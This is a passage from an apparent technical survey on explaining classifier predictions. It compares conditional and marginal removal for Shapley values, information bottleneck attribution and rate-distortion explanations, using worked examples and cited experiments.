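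If the two-bit model is optimal, $x_1$ has a PMI of 0.14 bits and an information gain of 0.06 bits for class $y$ at the input (1,1). Averaged over the dataset, its information gain is 0.30 bits, which is the mutual information between $x_1$ and the class once $x_2$ is known. Most of that average comes from the tenth of the inputs on which the bits differ. At (1,0), $x_2$ alone makes the wrong class more likely, and the information gain of $x_1$ is 2.42 bits. The low score at (1,1) is therefore specific to that input, where $x_2$ already makes the right answer likely.

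Real models are rarely optimal, but part of the result holds for any model, however inaccurate. Let $Z$ be a class drawn at random using the model's own probabilities. With exact conditional removal, information gain is exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of $Z$ with and without the part, and its average is exactly a mutual information with $Z$.

The difference between $Z$ and the true class can be large. If the true classes are coin tosses unrelated to either bit, the model is worthless, but its scores stay the same. The first bit still provides 0.30 bits about the model's answer, but none about the true class. The gap is smaller when the model's error is milder. If the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.95 and 0.05, the true PMI of $x_1$ at (1,1) is 0.11 bits, while the model's score is 0.14.

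The bits from conditional removal describe the model and the data together, because the model determines the answers and the data determine how well one could guess them without the missing part. In Yi and colleagues' maps, information gain measures what a patch reveals about VGG19's answer, provided that PatchSampler's replacements have the right probabilities.

### Credit for a part the model ignores

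Removing one part at a time never gives credit to a part that the model ignores, because replacing that part cannot change the output. The problem arises with Shapley values, which also require predictions with several parts missing. If the value of a set of parts $S$ is $\log_2 F(x_S)$, conditional removal gives the following credit at (1,1).

| Order in which the bits join | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
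|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first | 0.93 | 0 |
| $x_2$ first | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.53 | 0.39 |

The ignored bit gets 42% of the total. With marginal removal, $x_1$ gets 0.93 bits and $x_2$ gets nothing, whichever joins first.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider the credit for $x_2$ a mistake. They discuss SHAP, the software package with which Lundberg and Lee made Shapley values popular in machine learning. Lundberg and Lee defined removal as a conditional average but computed the marginal average, which they justified as an approximation for independent features. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average is the correct one, and that attempts to improve SHAP with better conditional averages are misguided.

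Their argument is about causes. The inputs of a program cause its output, which sounds trivial until one separates a property in the world from the number that somebody enters for it. A person's actual age is related to their income, but typing a different age into a form doesn't change the income on the next line. To find out what some inputs contribute, one should therefore fix them and let the others vary as they usually do. Judea Pearl's do-operator is the standard notation for such an intervention:

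$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\,\right] = \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S} \sim p(X_{\bar S})}\left[\,f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,\right].$$

The right-hand side is marginal removal. The intervention breaks the dependence between the fixed inputs and the others, which keep their dependence on one another. The argument requires no knowledge of causes outside the computer, such as whether a disease causes the symptoms on the form or the other way round.

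Janzing and colleagues also explain why conditional removal gives credit to a feature that the model doesn't use, even though one of the axioms behind Shapley values guarantees that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. The axiom applies to the game $v(S)$, not to the model $f$. Under conditional removal, knowing $x_2$ helps to predict $x_1$ and therefore the model's output, so $x_2$ contributes to the game even though the model never uses it.

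In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) shows that conditional Shapley values for two features are the average of the values under two causal accounts. In the two-bit example, the first row of the table gives the right causal scores if $x_1$ influences $x_2$, and the second row gives them if $x_2$ influences $x_1$. Conditional removal averages the two rows even if neither feature influences the other. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional removal treats correlation as causation and is fundamentally flawed.

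That conclusion follows if a score is supposed to measure how an input affects the output, but not if it is supposed to measure information. Somebody who knows only $x_2$ can predict the model's answer quite well, and the credit of 0.39 bits reflects that.

The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used health records of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model never received body mass index, but when they added it to the list of features to explain, conditional Shapley values gave it a clear score and the scores of the other features shrank. They suggest this could help detect bias, because a model may use other features as a stand-in for a sensitive one that its developers left out.

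### Two models with the same answers

Now suppose the two bits are always equal, so only (0,0) and (1,1) occur. Consider a second model that ignores $x_1$ and gives 0.95 if $x_2 = 1$ and 0.05 otherwise. The two models give the same output on every input that occurs. The table shows their scores at (1,1), in bits.

| Method | Model that uses $x_1$ | Model that uses $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, one bit at a time | $x_1$: 0, $x_2$: 0 | $x_1$: 0, $x_2$: 0 |
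| Conditional Shapley values | $x_1$: 0.46, $x_2$: 0.46 | $x_1$: 0.46, $x_2$: 0.46 |
| Marginal | $x_1$: 0.93, $x_2$: 0 | $x_1$: 0, $x_2$: 0.93 |

Removing one bit at a time now gives zero even to the bit the model uses, because the other bit always reveals it. Marginal removal distinguishes the models correctly, but only by running them on (0,1) and (1,0), which never occur and where training doesn't constrain the outputs. A third model could give 0.95 on both mixed pairs and still match the other two on every real input. Marginally removing either bit from (1,1) would then give that bit a score of zero.

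Janzing and colleagues use this same distribution as their example against conditional removal. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) use such cases to argue for conditional removal in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. When features constrain one another, the data occupy only a thin region of the space of possible inputs, which they call the data manifold. Many different functions agree inside that region. Conditional removal gives all of them the same scores, whereas marginal removal can give them very different ones.

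They demonstrated this with two neural networks that used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the people. The marginal Shapley value of sex was nevertheless zero for the second network, while the conditional values were similar for both. An auditor who relied on the marginal score would conclude that sex plays no part in the second network's predictions, although that network has largely the same bias as the first.

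Marginal removal gives the second network an accurate score of zero, because the network's output doesn't respond to the entry for sex. That might matter under a rule that forbids using the entry. But most auditors want to know whether the predictions vary with a person's sex through any input, and a marginal score of zero can't rule that out. Auditors can also use simpler checks, such as comparing the predictions for men and women.

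### The outlier experiment

The census networks have no agreed correct explanation, so Frye and colleagues also built a dataset that has one. Each of its 10,000 points has a hidden bit and 20 features. In 99% of the points, every feature is a noisy reading of the hidden bit. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features are noisy readings of the opposite bit. An isolation forest, a standard method of outlier detection, classified every point correctly at each noise level they tried.

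A point is an outlier here because its first five features disagree with the other fifteen. Frye and colleagues therefore counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features had the five largest Shapley values. With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional removal produced far fewer errors.

Marginal removal failed because it combined features from points with different hidden bits. The forest scored many of the altered inputs as outliers even without the five odd features. The calculation thus compared a real outlier with outliers it had created, so it couldn't isolate what was odd about the real one.

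This is the best experimental evidence against marginal removal, because the right answer is known. Two things limit how far it generalises. Outlier detection depends on broken correlations, which makes it particularly hard for a method that breaks correlations itself. The researchers also knew the formula that generated the data, so they could draw perfect conditional samples, which nobody can do for photographs.

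Frye and colleagues also tested the link between conditional scores and the data. They used a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD from survey answers about ten other drugs, and computed conditional Shapley values for that one model. They then trained a separate forest on every subset of the ten answers, 1,024 in all, and measured how much accuracy each answer added on average. The two sets of scores agreed. Conditional Shapley values of one good model can therefore indicate which features predict the outcome in the data, as the consistency theorem implies for an optimal model.

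Shapley values averaged over a dataset should also divide up the model's accuracy among its features. In one study, a model estimated the age of abalone, a type of shellfish, from four weights and three lengths, and one feature's average marginal value was strongly negative. This was probably because marginal removal gave too much weight to impossible combinations of weight and length, rather than because the feature made the model less accurate. The conditional values did not have this problem.

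### Loans and genes

Chen, Janizek and colleagues propose that the choice between marginal and conditional scores should depend on the purpose. They call marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data", and they describe a case where each works better than the other.

In the first case, a person wants to know why a bank's model turned down their loan application. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model of the log odds, to predict which borrowers would default. They let each hypothetical applicant change as many as ten features to their average values, in order of the features' scores. The predicted odds of default fell much further when marginal Shapley values determined the order.

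This result is close to a mathematical certainty. The marginal Shapley value of feature $i$ in a linear model is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its mean. That is exactly how much the model's output changes when somebody sets the feature to its mean, so the test rewards marginal values for measuring the same thing. It also concerns the numbers on the form rather than the applicant's life. Somebody who changes their actual circumstances will often change several features at once, and the predicted benefit can then be wrong.

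The second case comes from cancer research, where a biologist cares about the genes rather than any particular model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took gene activity data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. They therefore knew which genes a good ranking should contain. They used Lasso, a linear model that gives many features a weight of exactly zero and tends to pick a few from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also credited correlated genes that the model had left out.

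However, changing the model can also spread the credit. When the researchers used Elastic Net, which tends to share weight among correlated features, marginal values also reflected the correlations better. Biologists who want to learn about the data therefore don't necessarily need conditional removal.

Choosing by purpose is sensible, but the census networks show that "true to the model" is ambiguous. A programmer and an auditor may both want an explanation of the model, but the programmer wants to know which entries the function uses, while the auditor wants to know how the model treats real people. The answers differ whenever one feature can stand in for another.

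### Interventions that stay near the data

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, look for a compromise. Two of them had argued for marginal removal with Janzing. They still hold that removing a feature is an intervention, but they don't want the model's behaviour far from the data to affect the explanation. Their method, ManifoldShap, carries out marginal removal and then discards every altered input outside a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of acceptable inputs:

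$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in \mathcal{Z}\,\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\,f(X)\,\mathbb{1}(X \in \mathcal{Z}) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\,\right]}{P\left(X \in \mathcal{Z} \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right)}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(X \in \mathcal{Z})$ is 1 for inputs inside the region and 0 for all others. In practice, a second classifier estimates it by learning to recognise out-of-distribution inputs. This is much easier than learning the whole conditional distribution, because the classifier only has to accept or reject a complete input. Changes to the model outside $\mathcal{Z}$ can't affect the scores, so models that differ only on unreal inputs get the same scores.

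In the two-bit example, the result depends on which pairs the region $\mathcal{Z}$ includes. Suppose the bits agree 90% of the time. If $\mathcal{Z}$ includes all four pairs, ManifoldShap is the same as marginal removal, and $x_2$, which the model ignores, gets zero. If $\mathcal{Z}$ excludes the mixed pairs as too rare, fixing $x_2 = 1$ leaves only (1,1), and the prediction becomes 0.95. Then $x_2$ gets 0.46 bits, more than the 0.39 it gets from conditional removal.

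Taufiq and colleagues criticise conditional removal for giving similar scores to two correlated features when the model uses only one of them. Their own method, ManifoldShap, does the same here once the boundary excludes the mixed pairs. The effect should be weaker when features are loosely related, because most mixed inputs then stay inside the region. They report that ManifoldShap is significantly less sensitive to changes in the distribution of the features than other methods that stay close to the data. With photographs, it would also have to discard nearly all of its altered pictures, because a random patch rarely fits its surroundings.

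### The dispute since 2025

According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most widely used software packages now compute marginal removal, which SHAP's developers adopted because of its causal interpretation. Defenders of conditional removal maintain their own packages. One of these, *shapr* (2025), warns that marginal values can lead to misleading conclusions when features depend strongly on each other.

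The statistical theory of conditional values is also less developed. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) points out that existing software reports these values without provably reliable confidence intervals, and provides such intervals for scores averaged over a dataset. The intervals help users distinguish a real score from sampling noise, but they can't show whether the score measures what the user wants to know.

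Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes Shapley values name the version they computed. This would take no effort and prevent some confusion. Several recent papers go further and distinguish the questions that attribution methods answer. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, ask what a score of zero would mean for each method. A feature can be irrelevant because the function doesn't depend on it, because it adds no information once the other features are known, or because it carries no information on its own. In the original two-bit example, $x_2$ is irrelevant in the first two senses but not in the third, since by itself it provides 0.42 bits about the model's answer.

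Raskutti and colleagues prove that the first two senses coincide if the features exactly determine the outcome, no feature is fully determined by the others, and the function and distribution meet some technical requirements. The first condition holds automatically when the outcome is the model's own output, so redundancy between features is then the main reason the two senses can differ. The function depends on $x_1$, and removing $x_1$ conditionally gives it a positive score on average if the bits sometimes disagree, but a score of zero if they always agree.

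However, the theorem concerns only whether a score is zero. If the bits agree 99% of the time, the conditional score of $x_1$ at (1,1) is 0.014 bits, about a tenth of its value at 90% agreement. On an attribution map, a score this small looks like zero. Neighbouring patches of a photograph are rarely perfectly redundant, but they are often close enough that the difference matters little.

Conditional Shapley values mix these senses of relevance. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes a feature's predictive value on its own, its value after all the others, and the Shapley average over every possible ordering. In bits of information about the model's answer, these are 0.71, 0.30 and 0.51 for $x_1$, and 0.42, 0 and 0.21 for $x_2$. That $x_2$ adds nothing once $x_1$ is known can't be inferred from its Shapley value of 0.21, and two features with the same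 Shapley value can differ in whether they add anything to the others.

All these arguments assume that the choice of removal matters to the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The participants saw a model's risk score with one of eight kinds of Shapley values or with no explanation, and decided whether the case was a risk.

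None of the eight versions reliably improved the analysts' accuracy, but conditional values raised their confidence. Compared with no explanation, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times as high with conditional values and 1.11 times as high with marginal ones. Higher confidence without better decisions could lead analysts to trust a model too much.

The study's accuracy estimates are fairly imprecise, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It approximated the conditional values by giving more weight to similar cases in the data, and its results may not carry over to images or text. Still, the results don't support the idea that either side's scores help people make better decisions.

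### What each side has to concede

Supporters of conditional removal must accept that their scores can't establish how a model calculates its answer. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may look important even if the model doesn't use it, and that other removal methods may be better for studying the model's mechanism. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) is an extreme case because it estimates Shapley values from the data and the model's recorded predictions, without running the model at all. It describes its explanations as true to the data by necessity.

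Removing one part at a time avoids giving credit to unused parts, so in one respect the resulting scores are more informative than conditional Shapley values. If the replacements come from the right distribution, any nonzero score shows that the output depends on the part. A score of zero does not rule out dependence, because redundant parts can all score zero.

Ignoring unreal inputs is also a weakness when the inputs change after deployment. If two bits that always agreed in training begin to disagree, the model that uses $x_1$ and the model that uses $x_2$ will give different answers. Their conditional scores were identical, so nobody could have used them to predict which model would fail. Marginal scores would have shown the difference in this simple case.

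Supporters of marginal removal have to accept that their scores depend on outputs that training never constrained. Rozenfeld recognises the problem, giving the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence, but regards it as a practical difficulty that researchers can at least partly fix. More data can help with rare combinations of feature values but not with those that never occur, and a fix that makes the model behave sensibly on the latter changes the model being explained.

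Scores that closely follow the model's function also reflect chance effects of its training. When features are strongly correlated, the model may rely on one of them after one training run and on another after the next. In one experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the ranking was unstable for 23% of feature pairs across 50 models that differed only in their random seeds. A marginal score can therefore describe one trained model correctly but be a poor guide to the next model trained on the same data.

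## Does limiting information inside the network avoid unseen inputs?

All the removal methods so far change the picture itself. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, leave the picture intact and add noise to the output of one of the classifier's hidden layers. Their method, Information Bottleneck Attribution, tries to add as much noise as possible while the classifier still recognises the class. Regions whose information the classifier needs for this receive high scores, measured in bits. Because the picture has no hole or fill, the objection about unseen inputs no longer applies to it, though it may apply to the layers that process the noisy output.

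### Noise in a hidden layer

A hidden layer turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers, called activations. In the classifier VGG-16, the researchers chose a layer whose activations form a 28 by 28 grid with 512 numbers (channels) at each position, or about 401,000 activations in total. The method explains one photograph in five steps.

1. Run many pictures through the classifier and estimate the mean $\mu_R$ and variance $\sigma_R^2$ of each activation $R$.
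2. Run the photograph through the classifier and mix each activation with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same mean and variance, which gives $Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\epsilon$. If $\lambda$ is 1, the activation passes unchanged. If $\lambda$ is 0, noise replaces it completely.
3. Calculate the loss $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I$. The first term is the usual logarithmic penalty, which is low when the classifier gives the chosen class a high probability. The second is the amount of information about $R$ that passes, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts.
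4. Adjust every $\lambda$ to reduce the loss. The search starts at 0.993, with almost no noise, and takes ten steps. Each step uses ten copies of the photograph with different noise.
5. Add up the information over the channels at each position and enlarge the resulting map to the size of the photograph.

Schulz and colleagues call this the per-sample bottleneck because the search runs separately for every photograph. They also built a readout bottleneck, in which a second network predicts $\lambda$ from the classifier's activations at several depths. This second network has to be trained once on the whole training set, but new photographs then require no search. They recommend the per-sample version, which did better in their tests.

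The information that passes through one activation follows from a comparison of two Gaussians. If the activation's value is $r$, then $Z$ has mean $\lambda r + (1-\lambda)\mu_R$ and standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\sigma_R$. For someone who doesn't know $r$, the method assumes a Gaussian $Q(Z)$ with mean $\mu_R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the second distribution to the first. Writing $t = (r-\mu_R)/\sigma_R$ for the distance from the mean in standard deviations, it comes to

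$$D = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[-\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 t^2 - 1}{2}\right] \text{ bits}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a value two standard deviations from the mean passes about 1.18 bits, and a value at the mean passes about 0.46. Even a value at the mean passes some information, because a mixed value close to the mean makes an extreme original value unlikely. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the same two values pass 4.9 and 2.6 bits. An unusual activation therefore takes more bits to transmit than a typical one, and the search preserves it only if doing so improves the classification enough.

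### What a score of zero guarantees

The true distribution of $Z$ is too complicated to calculate, which is why the method assumes a Gaussian with independent activations. The assumption is wrong in general, but it errs in a known direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_I = I(R;Z) + D\big(P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z)\big) \ge I(R;Z).$$

The divergence on the right can't be negative, so the method may overstate how much information passes but never understates it. If a region's score is zero, no information from that region passed, and the classifier still recognised the class without it. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a locomotive on train tracks, where a map that gave the locomotive zero bits would prove that the classifier can make its prediction from the rest of the picture.

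The guarantee covers the information the classifier needs, which may be less than it uses. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the network might still use information from a zero-scored region when no noise is added. In the earlier example where either the beak or the feet are enough for "gull", the search can reduce the number of bits by suppressing the beak, which then scores zero even if the unmodified classifier relies on both. Schulz and colleagues also note that the method may discard some of the evidence in pictures with several objects of the same class. Unlike removing one patch at a time, the bottleneck at least finds one sufficient set of evidence.

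The guarantee also covers only positions in the hidden layer, not the pixels underneath them. In the VGG-16 layer, each activation depends on a square of 60 by 60 pixels, but neighbouring positions are only 8 pixels apart, so a pixel under a zero-scored position can still influence the prediction through the positions around it.

The bits in these maps measure information about the activations, whereas Yi and colleagues' PMI measures support for a class. One label out of ImageNet's 1,000 classes carries at most about 10 bits, but in one of the published maps the faces of some monkeys score up to 3 bits per pixel, so four pixels at that score exceed the limit. This is possible because a region can pass a lot of information about its activations even when only a little of it bears on the class.

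*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) criticises bottleneck methods on this ground and because the explanation changes with $\beta$. Schulz and colleagues' own results confirm the second point. They express $\beta$ relative to the number of activations, $k$. At $\beta = 1000/k$, the method discards everything, and the map for ResNet-50 is uniform. At $0.1/k$, the map looks similar to the one at $1/k$, but more information passes, so saying that a region provides 2 bits means little without the value of $\beta$.

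### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Schulz and colleagues compared their maps with ten baselines on two tests. First, they ran a tile-by-tile version of the deletion test twice, starting once with the highest-scored tiles and once with the lowest-scored. The degradation score is the area between the two curves, so a higher score is better and random maps get zero. Second, they took pictures with a box marked around the object and counted how many of the highest-scored pixels lay inside it. The table shows results for 14-by-14 tiles. Guided Grad-CAM, a method based on gradients and the activations of the last convolutional layer, was the strongest baseline for degradation.

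| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering one tile at a time | 0.231 | 0.404 | 0.341 | 0.358 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Per-sample bottleneck ($\beta = 10/k$) | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| Readout bottleneck | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |

The per-sample bottleneck beat every baseline in five of six settings, counting the results for smaller tiles. Its lead on degradation is small, and the researchers tuned its hyperparameters on the degradation score but used the suggested values for the baselines. Its lead on the box test is much larger, at 0.152 over the best baseline for each network. But that test assumes that the classifier relies on the object, so a faithful map would score badly if the classifier recognised trains by their tracks.

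When ResNet-50 misclassifies a picture, a map made for the correct label doesn't explain the mistake. ResNet-50 classified 76% of the test pictures correctly without the bottleneck and 98.4% with it, at $\beta = 10/k$. Schulz and colleagues explain that the search suppresses evidence against the target class, which it can do because it is given the correct label. For many pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, the search found a pattern of noise levels under which the network gets them right. The map then shows which activations are enough to produce the correct label in the altered network. Someone who wants to explain the original mistake should make the wrong class the target.

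The readout bottleneck doesn't receive the label when it explains a new picture, and it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 66% at the same $\beta$.

### Has the problem moved inward?

The later layers of a trained network have only ever received activations produced by real pictures. Schulz and colleagues chose noise with the same mean and variance as each activation so that the following layers would receive roughly familiar inputs. They warn that the match is imperfect, because $\lambda$ and $R$ both depend on the picture. Even with a fixed $\lambda$, mixing shrinks the variance:

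$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \left[\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\right]\sigma_R^2.$$

An equal mix of activation and noise has half the variance of the original activation. The variance matches exactly only when the activation passes through unchanged or noise replaces it completely.

Complete replacement causes a different problem, because the method draws the noise separately for each activation and ignores how activations depend on each other. If two Gaussian activations have a correlation of 0.9, they lie on opposite sides of their means in about 14% of pictures. With independent noise, this happens half the time, so later layers more often receive combinations of activations that are unusual for real pictures. The noise is cruder than marginal removal of a patch, which keeps the pixels within each pasted patch consistent with each other.

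*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) adapts the method to language models and justifies matching the mean and variance as a way to preserve the magnitude of the next layer's input. Matching them doesn't fully preserve this magnitude when activations are correlated. Suppose the next layer adds 100 activations of equal variance, each pair with a correlation of 0.1. Replacing them all with independent noise reduces the standard deviation of the sum to about 30% of its normal value, even though each activation's variance is unchanged.

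The most relevant measurements of whether such changes matter in practice come from research on other interventions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies activation patching, which copies part of a hidden layer's activations from one input to another, and related techniques. It first proves that patching can produce activations outside their natural range. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. The same can happen with nearly any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Independent noise also combines values that didn't occur together, so the argument applies to the bottleneck too.

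They then compared natural and altered activations for three popular techniques and found that the altered ones diverged in every case. However, they don't conclude that the techniques are invalid. A change $v$ is harmless to a later layer with weights $W$ if $Wv = 0$, because the layer's output stays the same. They call a change "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. The network may then give the expected answer for a reason unrelated to its normal operation.

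Telling these cases apart is difficult. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. Each pathway was inactive on all the test prompts but could activate when an intervention produced unusual activations. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions depended on them. Distance from the nearest natural activation did not reliably identify these interventions. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than the others were, so an intervention can mislead even when it looks normal.

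Interventions found by optimisation were especially prone to this. Liu and Chen used a technique called distributed alignment search to find a direction in the activations that controls the answer. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on planted pathways when those pathways involved visibly unusual activity in single units. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes relied on unusual activity. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the successes of a restricted search on a grammar task did.

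Information Bottleneck Attribution also optimises an intervention to produce a chosen answer, so it could have the same weakness, although none of these experiments tested it. It can only weaken activations and add random noise, so it has less freedom than distributed alignment search, which can choose any direction.

Some evidence also suggests that interventions can stay close to natural activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering, patching and adding noise in the language model Gemma 3 left the activations nearly parallel to the originals, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Their length stayed within 0.91 to 1.10 times the original, about the variation between ordinary inputs. These two measurements suggest that the interventions didn't grossly disrupt the activations, but they aren't enough to tell whether the changes broke the dependence between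 particular activations. The interventions were also small, whereas the bottleneck is designed to replace as much as possible.

A more thorough answer is to put the bottleneck into the network before training. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) does this with vision transformers and points out that the network is then analysed under the same conditions it was trained in. The later layers have learned to work with restricted information, so noise is no longer an unseen input to them. But this method can't explain an existing network that was trained without the bottleneck.

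Researchers have continued to adjust the noise for existing networks. *TIB* (2026), a version for image-and-text models, learns one noise variance for each example and uses it for all of that example's activations. This can change the overall strength of the noise but can't restore the dependence between activations.

### Taking the bottleneck back to the pixels

The maps from a hidden layer are blurry because a 28 by 28 grid has to cover the whole photograph. An earlier layer would give a finer grid, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) show in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that the method breaks down there. In early layers, the Gaussian assumption badly overstates the information that passes, so the search adds too much noise. In their example photograph of a broom, the broom's score fades as they move the bottleneck towards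 the input, and the information ends up spread over the whole picture.

Their extension, InputIBA, scores individual pixels in three stages. It first runs Schulz and colleagues' method at a deep layer, where the Gaussian assumption is reasonable. It then looks for a pixel mask $\lambda_G$ such that the photograph, after mixing with noise, produces the same distribution of activations at that layer as the first stage did. This matching uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces candidates and another is trained to distinguish them from the target. Finally, InputIBA optimises a second pixel mask, $\Lambda$, using the first as prior knowledge about which pixels matter.

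This prior changes what the information penalty measures. For a pixel value $t$ standard deviations from the mean, the penalty in natural-log units is

$$\ln\frac{1-\lambda_G\Lambda}{1-\Lambda} + \frac{(1-\Lambda)^2 + t^2\Lambda^2(1-\lambda_G)^2}{2(1-\lambda_G\Lambda)^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

If the first mask removed the pixel ($\lambda_G = 0$), the penalty follows the original formula, and with $\Lambda = 0.5$ it is 1.18 bits for a value two standard deviations from the mean. The penalty is zero if the first mask kept the pixel entirely ($\lambda_G = 1$). It therefore measures information beyond what the first mask already let through, which makes it hard to interpret as an absolute amount.

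InputIBA located objects more precisely than its predecessor, Information Bottleneck Attribution. It scored 0.476 on average on a measure of how much of the attribution falls inside the object's box, compared with 0.356 for the predecessor and 0.155 for Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method. It takes 24 seconds per picture on VGG-16. InputIBA also works for recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. For a film review, the predecessor gave nearly every word a high score, while InputIBA picked out relevant ones.

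However, InputIBA loses the main advantage of working inside the network, because the classifier again receives altered pictures, now with noisy pixels. The matching stage makes the deep activations of these pictures resemble those of the first bottleneck, which are themselves a mixture of signal and independent noise, so it doesn't make the pictures realistic either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that both methods assume independence and that a better approximation would not.

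### Rate–distortion explanations

A related line of work starts from lossy compression, where rate–distortion theory studies how short a description can be if the reconstruction may contain a certain amount of error. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, treat an explanation as a compressed picture. They look for the smallest set of pixels $S$ that preserves the classifier's output $\Phi(x)$ when random values replace all the others. If $y$ is the picture after that replacement, the distortion is

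$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Phi(x) - \Phi(y)\big)^2\right].$$

The rate is simply the number of pixels in $S$, so despite the name it isn't measured in bits.

Distortion can detect effects that an average hides. Suppose the classifier gives "gull" a probability of 0.8, and replacing the background changes it to 0.6 half the time and 1.0 the other half. The average is still 0.8, so the background's PMI is zero, but the distortion is 0.02 because each replacement moves the output by 0.2.

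Macdonald and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is extremely hard in the worst case, and that even approximating it is hard. Keeping all $d$ pixels gives a set at most $d$ times the smallest size, and unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of that size for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They therefore give each pixel a weight $s$ between 0 and 1 and minimise the distortion plus a penalty on the sum of the weights. The altered picture becomes $y = s\,x + (1-s)\,n$, which is the bottleneck's mixing formula applied to pixels.

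They tested this on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Starting from random pictures, they restored the pixels in order of their scores and measured how quickly the classifier's output returned to its original value. Their method did best when only a few pixels had been restored, but on the photographs, other methods did better once more had been restored. For a handwritten 6, the map highlighted an area at the top that distinguishes it from a 0 or an 8.

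The noise $n$ is drawn from a Gaussian fitted to the training images, independently of the pixels that remain. Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020), in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities*, raise the familiar objection that the resulting input may lie in a region where the classifier "has never developed a sufficient decision boundary". They keep the rate–distortion objective but use a generative model to fill in the removed parts, as Chang and colleagues do in FIDO.

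Their first application is a network that recognises musical instruments from single notes. They trained a GAN to fill in missing parts of a note's frequency spectrum. The maps showed that the network recognised one guitar note by its low frequencies, between 30 and 60 hertz. It also relied on frequencies that were almost silent, which suggests that their absence was informative. When they kept or replaced the entire magnitude or phase of the spectrum, phase mattered far more for guitars and magnitude far more for strings. These findings are plausible, and they show that the approach works with sound. They don't show that it gives better explanations, because the GAN had not fully converged and Heiß and colleagues don't compare its results with those from noise.

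Their second application shows that an input with parts missing isn't always unnatural. A network estimates the strength of a radio signal across a city from an incomplete map of buildings and a set of measurements. Heiß and colleagues assume that any subset of the measurements is a valid input, so in one version they leave some out. In another, a second network estimates the missing measurements. The first version shows which measurements make the estimated signal stronger, and the second shows which buildings and measurements make it weaker.

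*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) lists constants, noise and blur as out-of-distribution fills and only GAN inpainting as in-distribution. This classification is too simple, because Lindl and colleagues found that an older inpainting network can produce less realistic pictures than a flat colour does. Weights between 0 and 1 can also make the input unrealistic. At $s = 0.5$, the classifier receives an equal blend of the original and the fill, which looks like a double exposure even if both are natural. Heiß and colleagues report that their weights end up close to 0 or 1 in practice, but the search can pass through such blends on the way.

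### TimeX++ and the penalty for leaving the data

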